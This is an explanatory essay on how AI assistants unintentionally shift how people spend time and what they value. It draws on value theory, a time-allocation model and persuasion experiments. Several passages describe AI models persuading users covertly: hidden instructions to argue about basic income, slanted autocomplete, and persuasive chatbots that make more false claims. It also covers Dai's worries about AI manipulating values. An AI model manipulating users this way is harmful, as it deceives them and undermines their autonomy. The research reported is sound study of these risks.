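# How AI Assistants Unintentionally Change What People Do and Value

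## What does it mean for an assistant to shift what people do and value?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people ask in ordinary language for answers, drafts, advice or completed tasks. Assistants save a lot of time or effort on some tasks and very little on others. People who use one may therefore start to spend their time differently, and may eventually care about different things, even though neither they nor the company behind the assistant intended this. These two changes are easy to confuse, but the evidence that people's activities change is much stronger than the evidence that their values change lastingly.

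Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a week preparing materials and 20 talking with students. She starts using an assistant that lets her prepare materials twice as fast but doesn't speed up her conversations, such as a talk with a fifteen-year-old who has stopped handing in homework.

Suppose a few months later she spends 25 hours on materials and 15 with students. She could instead have kept her output the same, which now takes only ten hours, and given the spare ten to students. Her choice depends on how much she wants more or better materials. Her activity mix, meaning how she divides her time among activities, has changed. If the assistant caused the change, it is an activity shift. But there are at least three possible explanations for why she now divides her time this way.

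She may still want the same things. An hour on materials now produces twice as much, so she spends more hours on them, just as people eat more strawberries when they are in season without liking them any more.

Or her preferences may have changed. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as talking to a friend over talking to an AI. Choosing to spend an hour on materials more often doesn't show a change of preference, because that hour used to produce one worksheet and now produces two. Her preference has changed if she ranks the same two options differently than before, such as one finished worksheet and one conversation of a given length.

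Or her values may have changed. A value is a general goal, such as achievement or care for others, that guides choices across many situations. If the teacher now cares more about visible success and less about the people around her, the change should also appear outside the classroom, for instance in how she treats her friends or which jobs she applies for.

We can't tell from her timesheet which story is true. Taking the assistant away for a while would help. If she drifts back to 20 and 20, what she wants probably never changed. If she stays at 25 and 15 even though the worksheets are slow again, something about her has changed. But that might be a habit, or being out of practice at talking with teenagers, and have little to do with her values.

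In all three stories the shift is unintended, because neither she nor the developer aimed at it. She asked for worksheets and got them. A persuader, by contrast, picks a belief, attitude or choice in advance and tries to move someone towards it.

### What counts as a value

Psychologists disagree about how to define values, but many start from Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates his 1992 definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that serve as guiding principles for a person or group. Values are "trans-situational" because they apply across situations, whereas an attitude concerns one particular object. Someone's dislike of a certain school inspector is an attitude, which may come partly from valuing control over their own life. Because values vary in importance, how a person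 ranks them matters. Most people favour both success and kindness, but they differ over which to put first when they can't have both.

Schwartz traces values to three requirements of every society: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating their dealings with each other, and ensuring the survival and welfare of groups. He argues that values form a circle, because some are easy to pursue together and others conflict. Defying an authority expresses both a wish for independence and a taste for excitement, so those two values are next to each other. It conflicts with conformity, which is therefore on the opposite side of the circle. The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so dividing it into separate values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz's original theory had ten values, and the 2012 version has nineteen, in four groups.

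| Group | Values, in order round the circle | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | freedom of thought; freedom of action; stimulation; hedonism | personal |
| Self-enhancement | achievement; power over people; power through resources; face (protecting one's public image) | personal |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security; tradition; obeying rules; not upsetting others; humility | social, except personal security |
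| Self-transcendence | caring for people close to one; being dependable to them; justice and equality for all; protecting nature; tolerance | social |

Tolerance and freedom of thought are next to each other on the circle of values because both call for an open mind. The circle has four groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism, face and humility are on the borders between groups. The theory's 57-item questionnaire counts hedonism as openness to change, face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation, according to *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*.

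Values with a personal focus concern outcomes for oneself, while values with a social focus concern outcomes for other people or institutions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses this division to study whether talking to a chatbot about a dilemma changes what people give weight to. It classes all conservation values, including personal security, as social, whereas Schwartz and colleagues class personal security as personal. Someone who starts to worry more about their own safety would therefore count as shifting toward social values under the first grouping and toward personal values under the second.

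Schwartz and colleagues tested the theory on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their statistical analysis could tell all nineteen values apart, and the order of the values around the circle largely matched the prediction. However, the researchers recruited whoever was easy to recruit, and nearly two thirds of the participants were university students. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, later gave a Chinese version of the questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, and it also measured the nineteen values and four groups consistently. These results are decent support for using the scheme as a common vocabulary, even if one doubts that it is universal.

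In Schwartz's terms, the teacher who sits with a struggling student out of concern is acting on the value of caring. If she polishes a slide deck so that colleagues will admire it, she is acting on achievement, which means success by other people's standards. But she might also make the slides because she cares about the students, or hold long conversations because she wants to win a prize for mentoring. Because the same activity can serve different values, even a large shift of hours from conversation to preparation is weak evidence about what she values.

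A person's value hierarchy is also distinct from their value priorities. The hierarchy is their lasting ranking of values, and it usually changes over years. The priorities are the relative weight they give to different values in a particular judgment, and these can change within minutes. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay put. The person asks an assistant what to consider. The assistant lists points on both sides and recommends nothing, but it might still focus on the career. If advancement then counts for more in the decision than it otherwise would have, the person's value priorities have shifted, though their value hierarchy may not have changed.

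A temporary shift in values can still matter, because the values active when a person makes a choice are the ones that best predict it, and the choice can have lasting effects. Someone may accept a job in an afternoon and live with that decision for a decade. Shifts also don't divide neatly into those that last minutes and those that last years. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's reported priorities, for example by asking them to analyse their reasons for holding a named value. The effects were small to medium. After one 30-minute exercise, researchers could still detect an effect four weeks later, which is longer than a passing mood usually lasts but short for a change in someone's outlook on life.

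A value shift occurs when using an assistant changes either the priorities or the hierarchy, and anyone who claims a shift needs to specify which changed.

### Where assistants help and where they don't

The teacher's AI assistant is fast at one task and useless at another. Real assistants are less extreme, but in late 2026 their abilities are still very uneven, a pattern researchers often call the "jagged frontier".

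Assistants are strongest at code, text and mathematics whose answers someone can check. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. They study how the same models do on easy questions. They wrote 544, covering tasks such as sorting a list, following an arrow in a picture or counting coffee mugs, and gave them to 18 models.

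The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four near-identical variants, and under a stricter standard, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each. Under that standard, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on families with pictures. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped a great deal with symbolic questions but hardly at all with visual ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it added 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic families and 3 on visual families.

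People did best on the visual questions (84%) and worst on the mathematical ones (76%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The two groups didn't answer identical sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, which makes assistants look less reliable than they are in ordinary use.

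The same caution applies to *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures. The researchers kept a question only if three people had answered it correctly, then removed those that were too easy for models. The best of the eight models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right overall with three tries at each question. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 27.5% on counting. A teacher who asks an assistant for a quiz on photosynthesis can expect a good one within a minute or so, but if she photographs a crowded wall of student posters and asks how many mention chlorophyll, she should check the count.

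Assistants are also weaker where nobody can easily verify the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. Most models did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models well. The best model also scored higher (69%) on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Still, models seem to be mediocre judges of whether a proposal is worth carrying out, even though they can write one in minutes.

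Any list of AI weaknesses goes out of date quickly. Unfamiliar puzzles used to be a standard example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of new interactive games. Vision is also improving. Under the sixteen-out-of-sixteen rule, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on Kelly and colleagues' visual families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%.

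But test scores measure ability, while an assistant changes someone's week by saving time or effort. A draft that needs an hour of checking may save nothing, which is probably one reason assistants are so useful for code that people can check by running it. And some activities can't be sped up. The teacher's student wants to talk to the teacher, so a half-hour conversation still takes half an hour of the teacher's time. Such differences in time saved come from the activities themselves, so there is no reason to expect better models to remove them.

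The tasks people get help with also vary by job. Anthropic (2026) looked at which parts of each occupation people bring to its assistant, Claude. For travel agents, these include complicated planning, which leaves selling tickets and collecting payments. For property managers, they include bookkeeping, which leaves negotiating contracts and dealing with stakeholders. The remaining work is a projection, because Anthropic assumed that the assisted tasks would shrink as a share of the job.

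### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Google's Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users in May 2026.

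*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand et al., 2026) classified nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Over 86% of the conversational ones took place outside work. They touched on activities that fill about 98% of Americans' waking hours, and people tended to ask more about the things they spend more time on. Questions about government services and civic obligations were an exception, almost twenty times as common as would be expected from the time people spend on them.

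People use AI in many occupations, but usually for a small share of the work. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21% of the job's tasks. The sample excludes paid business use of Google's models through its programming interface, so the real figure may well be higher.

The leading uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and looking for information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) classifies messages as "asking" when the user wants information or clarification, "doing" when they want the assistant to produce something or carry out a task, and "expressing" when they share a view or a feeling without wanting anything back. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere, and asking remains the largest category outside work. These figures cover only personal accounts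 and exclude OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so they probably understate technical work.

Usage logs of this kind show what people use an assistant for, but not what they would have done with that time otherwise. An activity shift is the difference between the two.

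## How do such shifts differ from requested help and from persuasion?

An assistant can change how people spend their time in several ways, only some of them unintended. The teacher gets requested help if she tells her assistant that she wants five more hours a week with students and it rearranges her timetable as she asked. The shift is unintended if she asks only for worksheets and drifts into spending more time on them. It is persuasion if a publisher of teaching materials offers her a free assistant that it has instructed to bring up the importance of good materials whenever possible, and after a while she agrees and spends more time on materials.

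Four tests tell these cases apart.

| Test | Requested help | Unintended shift | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination: did anyone choose the outcome in advance? | Yes, the teacher | No | Yes, the publisher |
| Task or mind: what does the assistant work on? | Her timetable | Her worksheets | Her view of what matters in teaching |
| Evenness: would the effect vanish if the assistant were equally good at everything? | No | Mostly | No |
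| Request: did the user ask for the change? | Yes | No, she asked for worksheets | No |

The destination test depends on what people intended, so the teacher can't settle it by rereading her conversations. The teacher who drifts and the teacher whom the publisher persuades may end up spending their weeks the same way, and someone would have to see the publisher's instructions to tell the two cases apart. If a developer foresees that teachers will make more worksheets but doesn't aim for that outcome, the shift still counts as unintended.

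The evenness test includes the word "mostly" because an assistant that sped up everything equally would still leave the teacher with more time. Her mix of activities might then change a little, just as someone whose income doubles rarely buys twice as much bread. But the part of the shift caused by worksheets taking less time relative to conversation would disappear. The publisher's sales pitch would still work just as well.

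People also sometimes ask to be persuaded. If the teacher asks her assistant to talk her out of marking until midnight, the assistant is trying to change her mind with a particular goal, but she chose that goal, so this is still requested help. Vague requests are harder to classify, because someone who asks for help to "be a better teacher" has asked for a change but left much of its direction to the assistant.

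The boundary between helping with a task and affecting how someone thinks is the easiest to cross. Rahman and colleagues found that even a chat that recommends nothing can briefly change which values people give weight to. An assistant can therefore affect someone's thinking without anyone having chosen what the change would be.

### Corrupting values by accident and on purpose

In 2018, the AI safety writer Wei Dai made a distinction similar to the destination test. He thought researchers were neglecting both the risk that a well-meaning AI unintentionally damages people's values and the risk that someone uses an AI to deliberately change other people's values.

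Dai's worry about accidents starts from the known tendency of machine learning systems to fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. People can also construct "adversarial examples", such as a photograph altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. Dai saw no reason to think human values are different. They may make sense only in a fairly small range of situations and produce more or less random results outside it.

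A well-meaning AI could push people out of that range by giving them new powers, or putting them in new situations, faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could create options that some part of them can't resist, such as much stronger versions of today's social media and video games. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing while sincerely trying to work out what its users want.

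Dai argued that some values are less arbitrary than others, in answer to the objection that a person's values can't be wrong about an unfamiliar situation because there is nothing else to check them against. A value with a deep justification seems to have a better claim than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and a snap reaction to a completely alien situation looks more like the cosmic ray case. As an everyday example, he suggested that ineffective charities may succeed by appealing to whatever part of the mind estimates how much good we are doing.

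The teacher's drift towards worksheets is much milder than anything on Dai's list, but it is similar in that nobody chose the outcome and she didn't ask for it. Dai's problem is wider than uneven help, because an AI that was equally good at everything could still invent an irresistible game. Uneven help is still part of the problem on a larger scale, since Dai expected AI to speed up new technologies, including addictive ones, more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

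Dai's worry about deliberate manipulation assumes a world with many AIs that serve different owners, who each have a reason to shift other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai argued that the attacker has the easier job, because manipulation is a straightforward optimisation problem. The attacker knows the goal and can check progress by seeing whether the target holds the desired values or acts on them. A defender has no such measure, because it isn't clear how to separate manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop people from learning anything that might improve their values. People who are unsure what they value are therefore at a particular disadvantage, whereas someone with simple, fixed values can tell an AI to block every message that might change them.

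Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, which should help them notice when a situation is misleading. Shah expected quick intuitions to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but didn't think this was obviously true of careful reasoning.

Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. Dai thought this check might often protect people against other humans but would probably fail against a much stronger optimiser, and cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where it had already failed against humans. Shah mostly agreed, but noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in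 environments very different from the ones humans evolved in.

The two were arguing about AIs far more capable than any that existed in 2018. Large experiments on AI persuasion have since tested parts of both positions.

### How well deliberate persuasion works

The largest of these experiments comes close to directly testing Dai's claim about optimisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move each person towards a position the researchers had picked in advance, in a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

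A typical version of the set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained.

The researchers then optimised for persuasion by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the one with the highest predicted effect was sent. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. Dai seems to have been right that persuasion is easy to measure and train towards, but the gains were modest. The same method added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, never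 added more than one point.

Information helped more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce more false claims.

This is a problem for Shah's hope, because careful reasoning is supposed to evaluate exactly this kind of stream of factual claims. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that people were poor at it. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans in the study, including elite debaters who had prepared for hours. An AI limited to human typing speed and message length was no more persuasive than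 debaters who had trained against it.

But most of the AI's effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is still detectable and surprisingly durable for one short conversation.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to shift moral judgments rather than political attitudes. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each participant then discussed four acts with a chatbot prompted to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The chats lasted about five minutes. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above five, and for a stricter view if they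 had rated it below five.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings didn't change significantly after the neutral chats.

This result calls for some caution because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so they wouldn't reveal such a drift. Teng and colleagues report an additional check that ruled it out, but with 47 people at the follow-up, a replication would be useful. The paper's title is also broader than what the study measured. Someone who judges nepotism less harshly has changed a moral judgment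 about particular acts, which might or might not reflect a change in their values.

Other experiments suggest that Shah was at least partly right about people's defences. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some of their 3,208 American participants before a political chat that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. It didn't measurably lower people's general trust in AI, and telling them which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

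*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a similar result, but for a less reassuring reason. Its 2,144 participants each held a view about economics that most academic economists reject, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it while staying truthful. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. The people told this also wrote more and argued back more. In a sense they were reasoning harder, but against claims that were probably correct. This supports Dai's point about defence, since a defence that blocks accurate corrections along with propaganda doesn't tell the two apart.

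Almost all of these studies pay people to have a conversation about one topic, whereas ordinary users mostly want to get something done. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for three months. For the last eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant throughout and then had a single, openly persuasive chat.

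Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open chat moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, that is a shift of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately. But hidden persuasion moved people less than a third as much as the open chat even when they had a conversation with an opening to raise the topic within a day of the final survey.

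The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade users. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. When it came up, the assistant devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users still rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

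Persuasion experiments can't show whether unintended shifts are large or small, even if persuasion itself has small effects. A persuader has to wait for a relevant topic to come up, and economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations. Uneven help can influence the teacher whenever she asks for a worksheet, because each one saves her time. There is also no slanted message for her to notice and resent.

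### Writing assistants that lean to one side

The four tests give clear answers for the teacher because her three cases are so different. Writing assistants that favour one side of a debate are harder to classify because the user asks for help with a sentence, and the help happens to include an opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, powered by the now very old model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side.

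People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for it in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. This suggests that they weren't only accepting suggestions because it was easier than typing. The assistant that criticised social media had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Both effects are small by the usual standards (0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations).

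Most users didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion". A language model may favor certain views by accident, without even its developers knowing.

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, on standardised testing in schools, one group wrote with AI suggestions that favoured testing, another read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and a third had no help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with no help, and had a stronger effect than the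 list. So the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect, and something about seeing them while writing seems to matter.

It isn't clear what causes these shifts in opinion. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer what they think from their own words. The suggestions might also keep them thinking about one side's arguments. About 30% of users accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too, which fits the last explanation best. But people who refuse every suggestion may differ from other users in many ways, so this is only weak evidence.

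The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so they could see how each person's views changed. They warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither made a difference, as co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

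A warning halved the effect of a political chatbot but did nothing against autocomplete, possibly because people can argue with a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued back when they suspected bias, but a half-finished sentence in one's own paragraph doesn't prompt a rebuttal. The contrast might also simply reflect the studies' different topics, models and warnings. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each suggestion to work. If the contrast does depend on whether people can argue back, Shah's defence works only when people notice that there is an argument to reason about.

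If the four tests are conditions for an unintended shift, slanted writing assistants easily pass some of them. They pass the request test because users asked for words, not new opinions. They also pass the evenness test because they make one opinion easier to write than its opposite. If they helped equally with both, the pull towards one side should disappear.

Such shifts only partly meet the test that help should act on the task rather than on the user's mind. When an assistant helps with an opinion piece, it works on the user's text, but the text states what the user thinks, so changing it also means working on the user's views. An opinion piece differs in this way from a worksheet on photosynthesis, which doesn't express the user's views.

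The destination test gives different results for assistants that show users the same suggestions. The assistants in these experiments fail it because researchers chose the direction beforehand. An assistant that a company or government had slanted on purpose would fail for the same reason. One that picked up the same lean by accident from its training data would pass, although the answer would be less obvious if training had rewarded it for influencing users.

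Whether accidental leans move anyone is much less certain. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side, a much heavier slant than most assistants are likely to have by accident. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's own political position. It found no effect when the same models talked naturally, without steering, and the data were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the study had set out to detect. That study tested conversation rather than autocomplete, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a writing assistant with only its natural lean.

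## Why does uneven help change how people spend their time?

The teacher may divide her week differently just because worksheets now take half as long. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how people respond to this kind of change.

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker observed that people combine goods with time to produce what they want. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time. Its full cost is the ticket price plus the value of what the playgoer could have done instead. If the ticket costs $40 and the evening takes three hours worth $20 each, the full cost is $100, of which $60 is time.

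An activity's time price is the time it takes to get a given result, and a faster method lowers it. Becker's examples of faster methods include supermarkets, cars, telephones and electric razors. For the teacher, the assistant cuts the time price of a worksheet from an hour to half an hour.

Saving time outside work affects how much people work in two opposing ways. Becker considered what would happen if everything people do outside work became faster by the same percentage. Time-consuming activities would become more attractive compared with the rest because they would save the most time, so people would do more of them and work less. But people would also be better off and want more of everything, including things they have to buy, so they would work more. Either effect can be larger. People don't have to calculate for this to happen, because even those who act on impulse or habit tend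 to buy less of what becomes more expensive, as Becker noted.

### The teacher's 40 hours

A simple model shows what determines which way the teacher's time shifts. Suppose she divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks. If she spends t(i) hours on task i and works at speed a(i), her output is a(i) × t(i). The weight w(i) represents how much that output matters to her. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily she accepts more of one output in place of another. If the time needed to produce a unit of materials falls by 1% relative to conversation, she wants about s% more materials relative to conversation.

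Economists often combine these ingredients in a standard formula for how good her week is overall:

V = [sum over all tasks of w(i) × (a(i) × t(i))^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

(At s = 1 the exponents break down, and a product of the outputs, each raised to the power of its weight, takes the formula's place.)

In the best possible week, the last hour on each task adds the same amount of value, because otherwise she could do better by moving an hour from one task to another. The last hour on task i adds an amount proportional to w(i) × a(i) × (a(i) × t(i))^(−1/s). Setting this equal across tasks and solving for time gives:

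t(i) is proportional to w(i)^s × a(i)^(s−1)

The exponent s − 1 combines Becker's two effects. When her speed at materials doubles, she wants 2^s times as many of them relative to conversation. But each one takes half as long, so her time on materials relative to conversation is multiplied by 2^s ÷ 2, or 2^(s−1).

Before she had the assistant, she was equally fast at both tasks and spent 20 hours on each, so her weights are equal. This is what happens to her 40 hours when the assistant doubles her speed at materials:

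| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Hours on materials | Hours with students | Output of materials (20 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 33.1 |

She makes more materials in every row, but she spends more time on them only if s is above 1. Better help with a task can therefore raise or lower the time people spend on it, even if what they want stays the same.

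The value of s depends on what the activities are for. If the teacher wants a class to understand photosynthesis, a good worksheet can replace some of her explanations, so s may be high. But worksheets can't replace a talk with a student who has stopped handing in homework. And if worksheets mostly raise questions that students want to discuss with her, s is low, and making worksheets faster should lead to more conversation.

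Even if she insists on a fixed proportion between the two outputs (s close to zero), she still spends 13.3 hours on materials. She would cut back to the ten hours that her old output now requires only if she wanted no more materials, however little time they took. The model leaves out this possibility, but it is realistic for some tasks. For example, few people want to file more tax returns just because filing has become easier.

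The model also supports the evenness test. If the assistant doubled her speed at everything, the speeds would cancel out in the formula and she would still split her week 20–20.

In *AI, household time, and productivity*, Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) apply Becker's approach to AI at home and conclude that its effects will depend on how much more AI lets people do with their time and money, and on how easily one activity can replace another. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) use a related model to infer from changes in browsing time how much faster ChatGPT makes household tasks. They find that households that adopt ChatGPT spend more time on online leisure, but they also cite a study in which workers more exposed to AI worked longer hours.

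### Prices before tastes

In the model, the teacher's week changes a lot while her wants stay fixed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought economists should try to explain nearly all behaviour this way. They took the title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that tastes are as stable as the Rocky Mountains and much the same for everyone. People usually take it to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to what someone likes. On Stigler and Becker's reading, when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden prices that depend on time, skill and knowledge.

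Anyone can explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that tastes changed, so that explanation predicts very little. A price change gives a more specific prediction, because people should do less of something when it becomes more expensive.

Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. They argued that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it because listening builds skill, not because their tastes change. With more skill, people get more appreciation from each hour of listening, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. They then consume more appreciation, but they spend more hours listening only if their demand responds strongly enough to this drop in time per unit. This is the same kind of condition as s being above 1.

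They explained habits similarly. Making a new decision takes effort and information, so keeping a habit is often sensible when a change is small or temporary. A lasting change usually affects young people more, because they have fewer old skills that could become less useful and more years to use new ones. A teacher two years from retirement might ignore the assistant while her new colleague reorganises his week around it, even if both care equally about talking with students.

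A change in how someone spends their time doesn't by itself show that an AI assistant has changed their values. Suppose, as before, that the teacher drifts to 25 hours on materials and 15 with students. Her weights may be unchanged, with s, the elasticity of substitution between the two activities, at about 1.74. Or s may be 1, in which case the weight she gives materials relative to conversation has risen by two thirds. Her timesheet fits both explanations equally well, though taking the assistant away could help distinguish them.

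But Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody can prove their thesis directly and that we have to judge it by how useful it is. Hidden prices also make it hard to refute. They argued, for example, that advertising doesn't change people's tastes, only their beliefs, correct or not, about what a product will do for them. By the same reasoning, a publisher that persuades the teacher to spend more time on materials hasn't changed her tastes either. If we can always explain a change in behaviour by a hidden price, we will never recognise a change in values.

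In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause people's choices. On this view, there is a fact about whether someone's preferences have changed, even if it is more convenient to assume that tastes are fixed. They separate fundamental preferences from those that people derive from information. Someone offered two lottery tickets has no reason to prefer either until they learn that the left one is the winner. Their fundamental preferences haven't changed, because they wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli think fundamental preferences sometimes change too, and that new information can't explain every case of a child who wanted to be a firefighter and became a happy tax accountant.

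The teacher might also have learned that good worksheets help her students more than she thought, and now prefer making them for the same reasons she used to prefer conversations. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* discusses two models in which fundamental desires stay fixed. One explains all changes in preference by new information, and the other adds changes in people's prior beliefs. Anyone who claims that an assistant changed someone's values should therefore check what that person now believes, as well as how long tasks take.

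### Rewards, practice and new tasks

The weights in the model combine what the teacher cares about with what others reward her for. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

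Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, because the case for rewarding a measurable task weakens as the other tasks competing for someone's attention get harder to measure. A fixed salary can be best even when one task can be measured well. Employers can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

Assistants make this problem worse because they are best at work whose results people can check, and such work is often also easy to count. Suppose the teacher's school starts to count materials in her appraisal, which makes them worth 25% more to her. With s = 2, her hours on materials would rise from 20 to 24.4 without the assistant and from 26.7 to 30.3 with it, leaving fewer than ten hours for students in the second case. Someone who saw only her hours might conclude that she no longer cares much about students, when she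 is responding to a faster tool and a new appraisal form.

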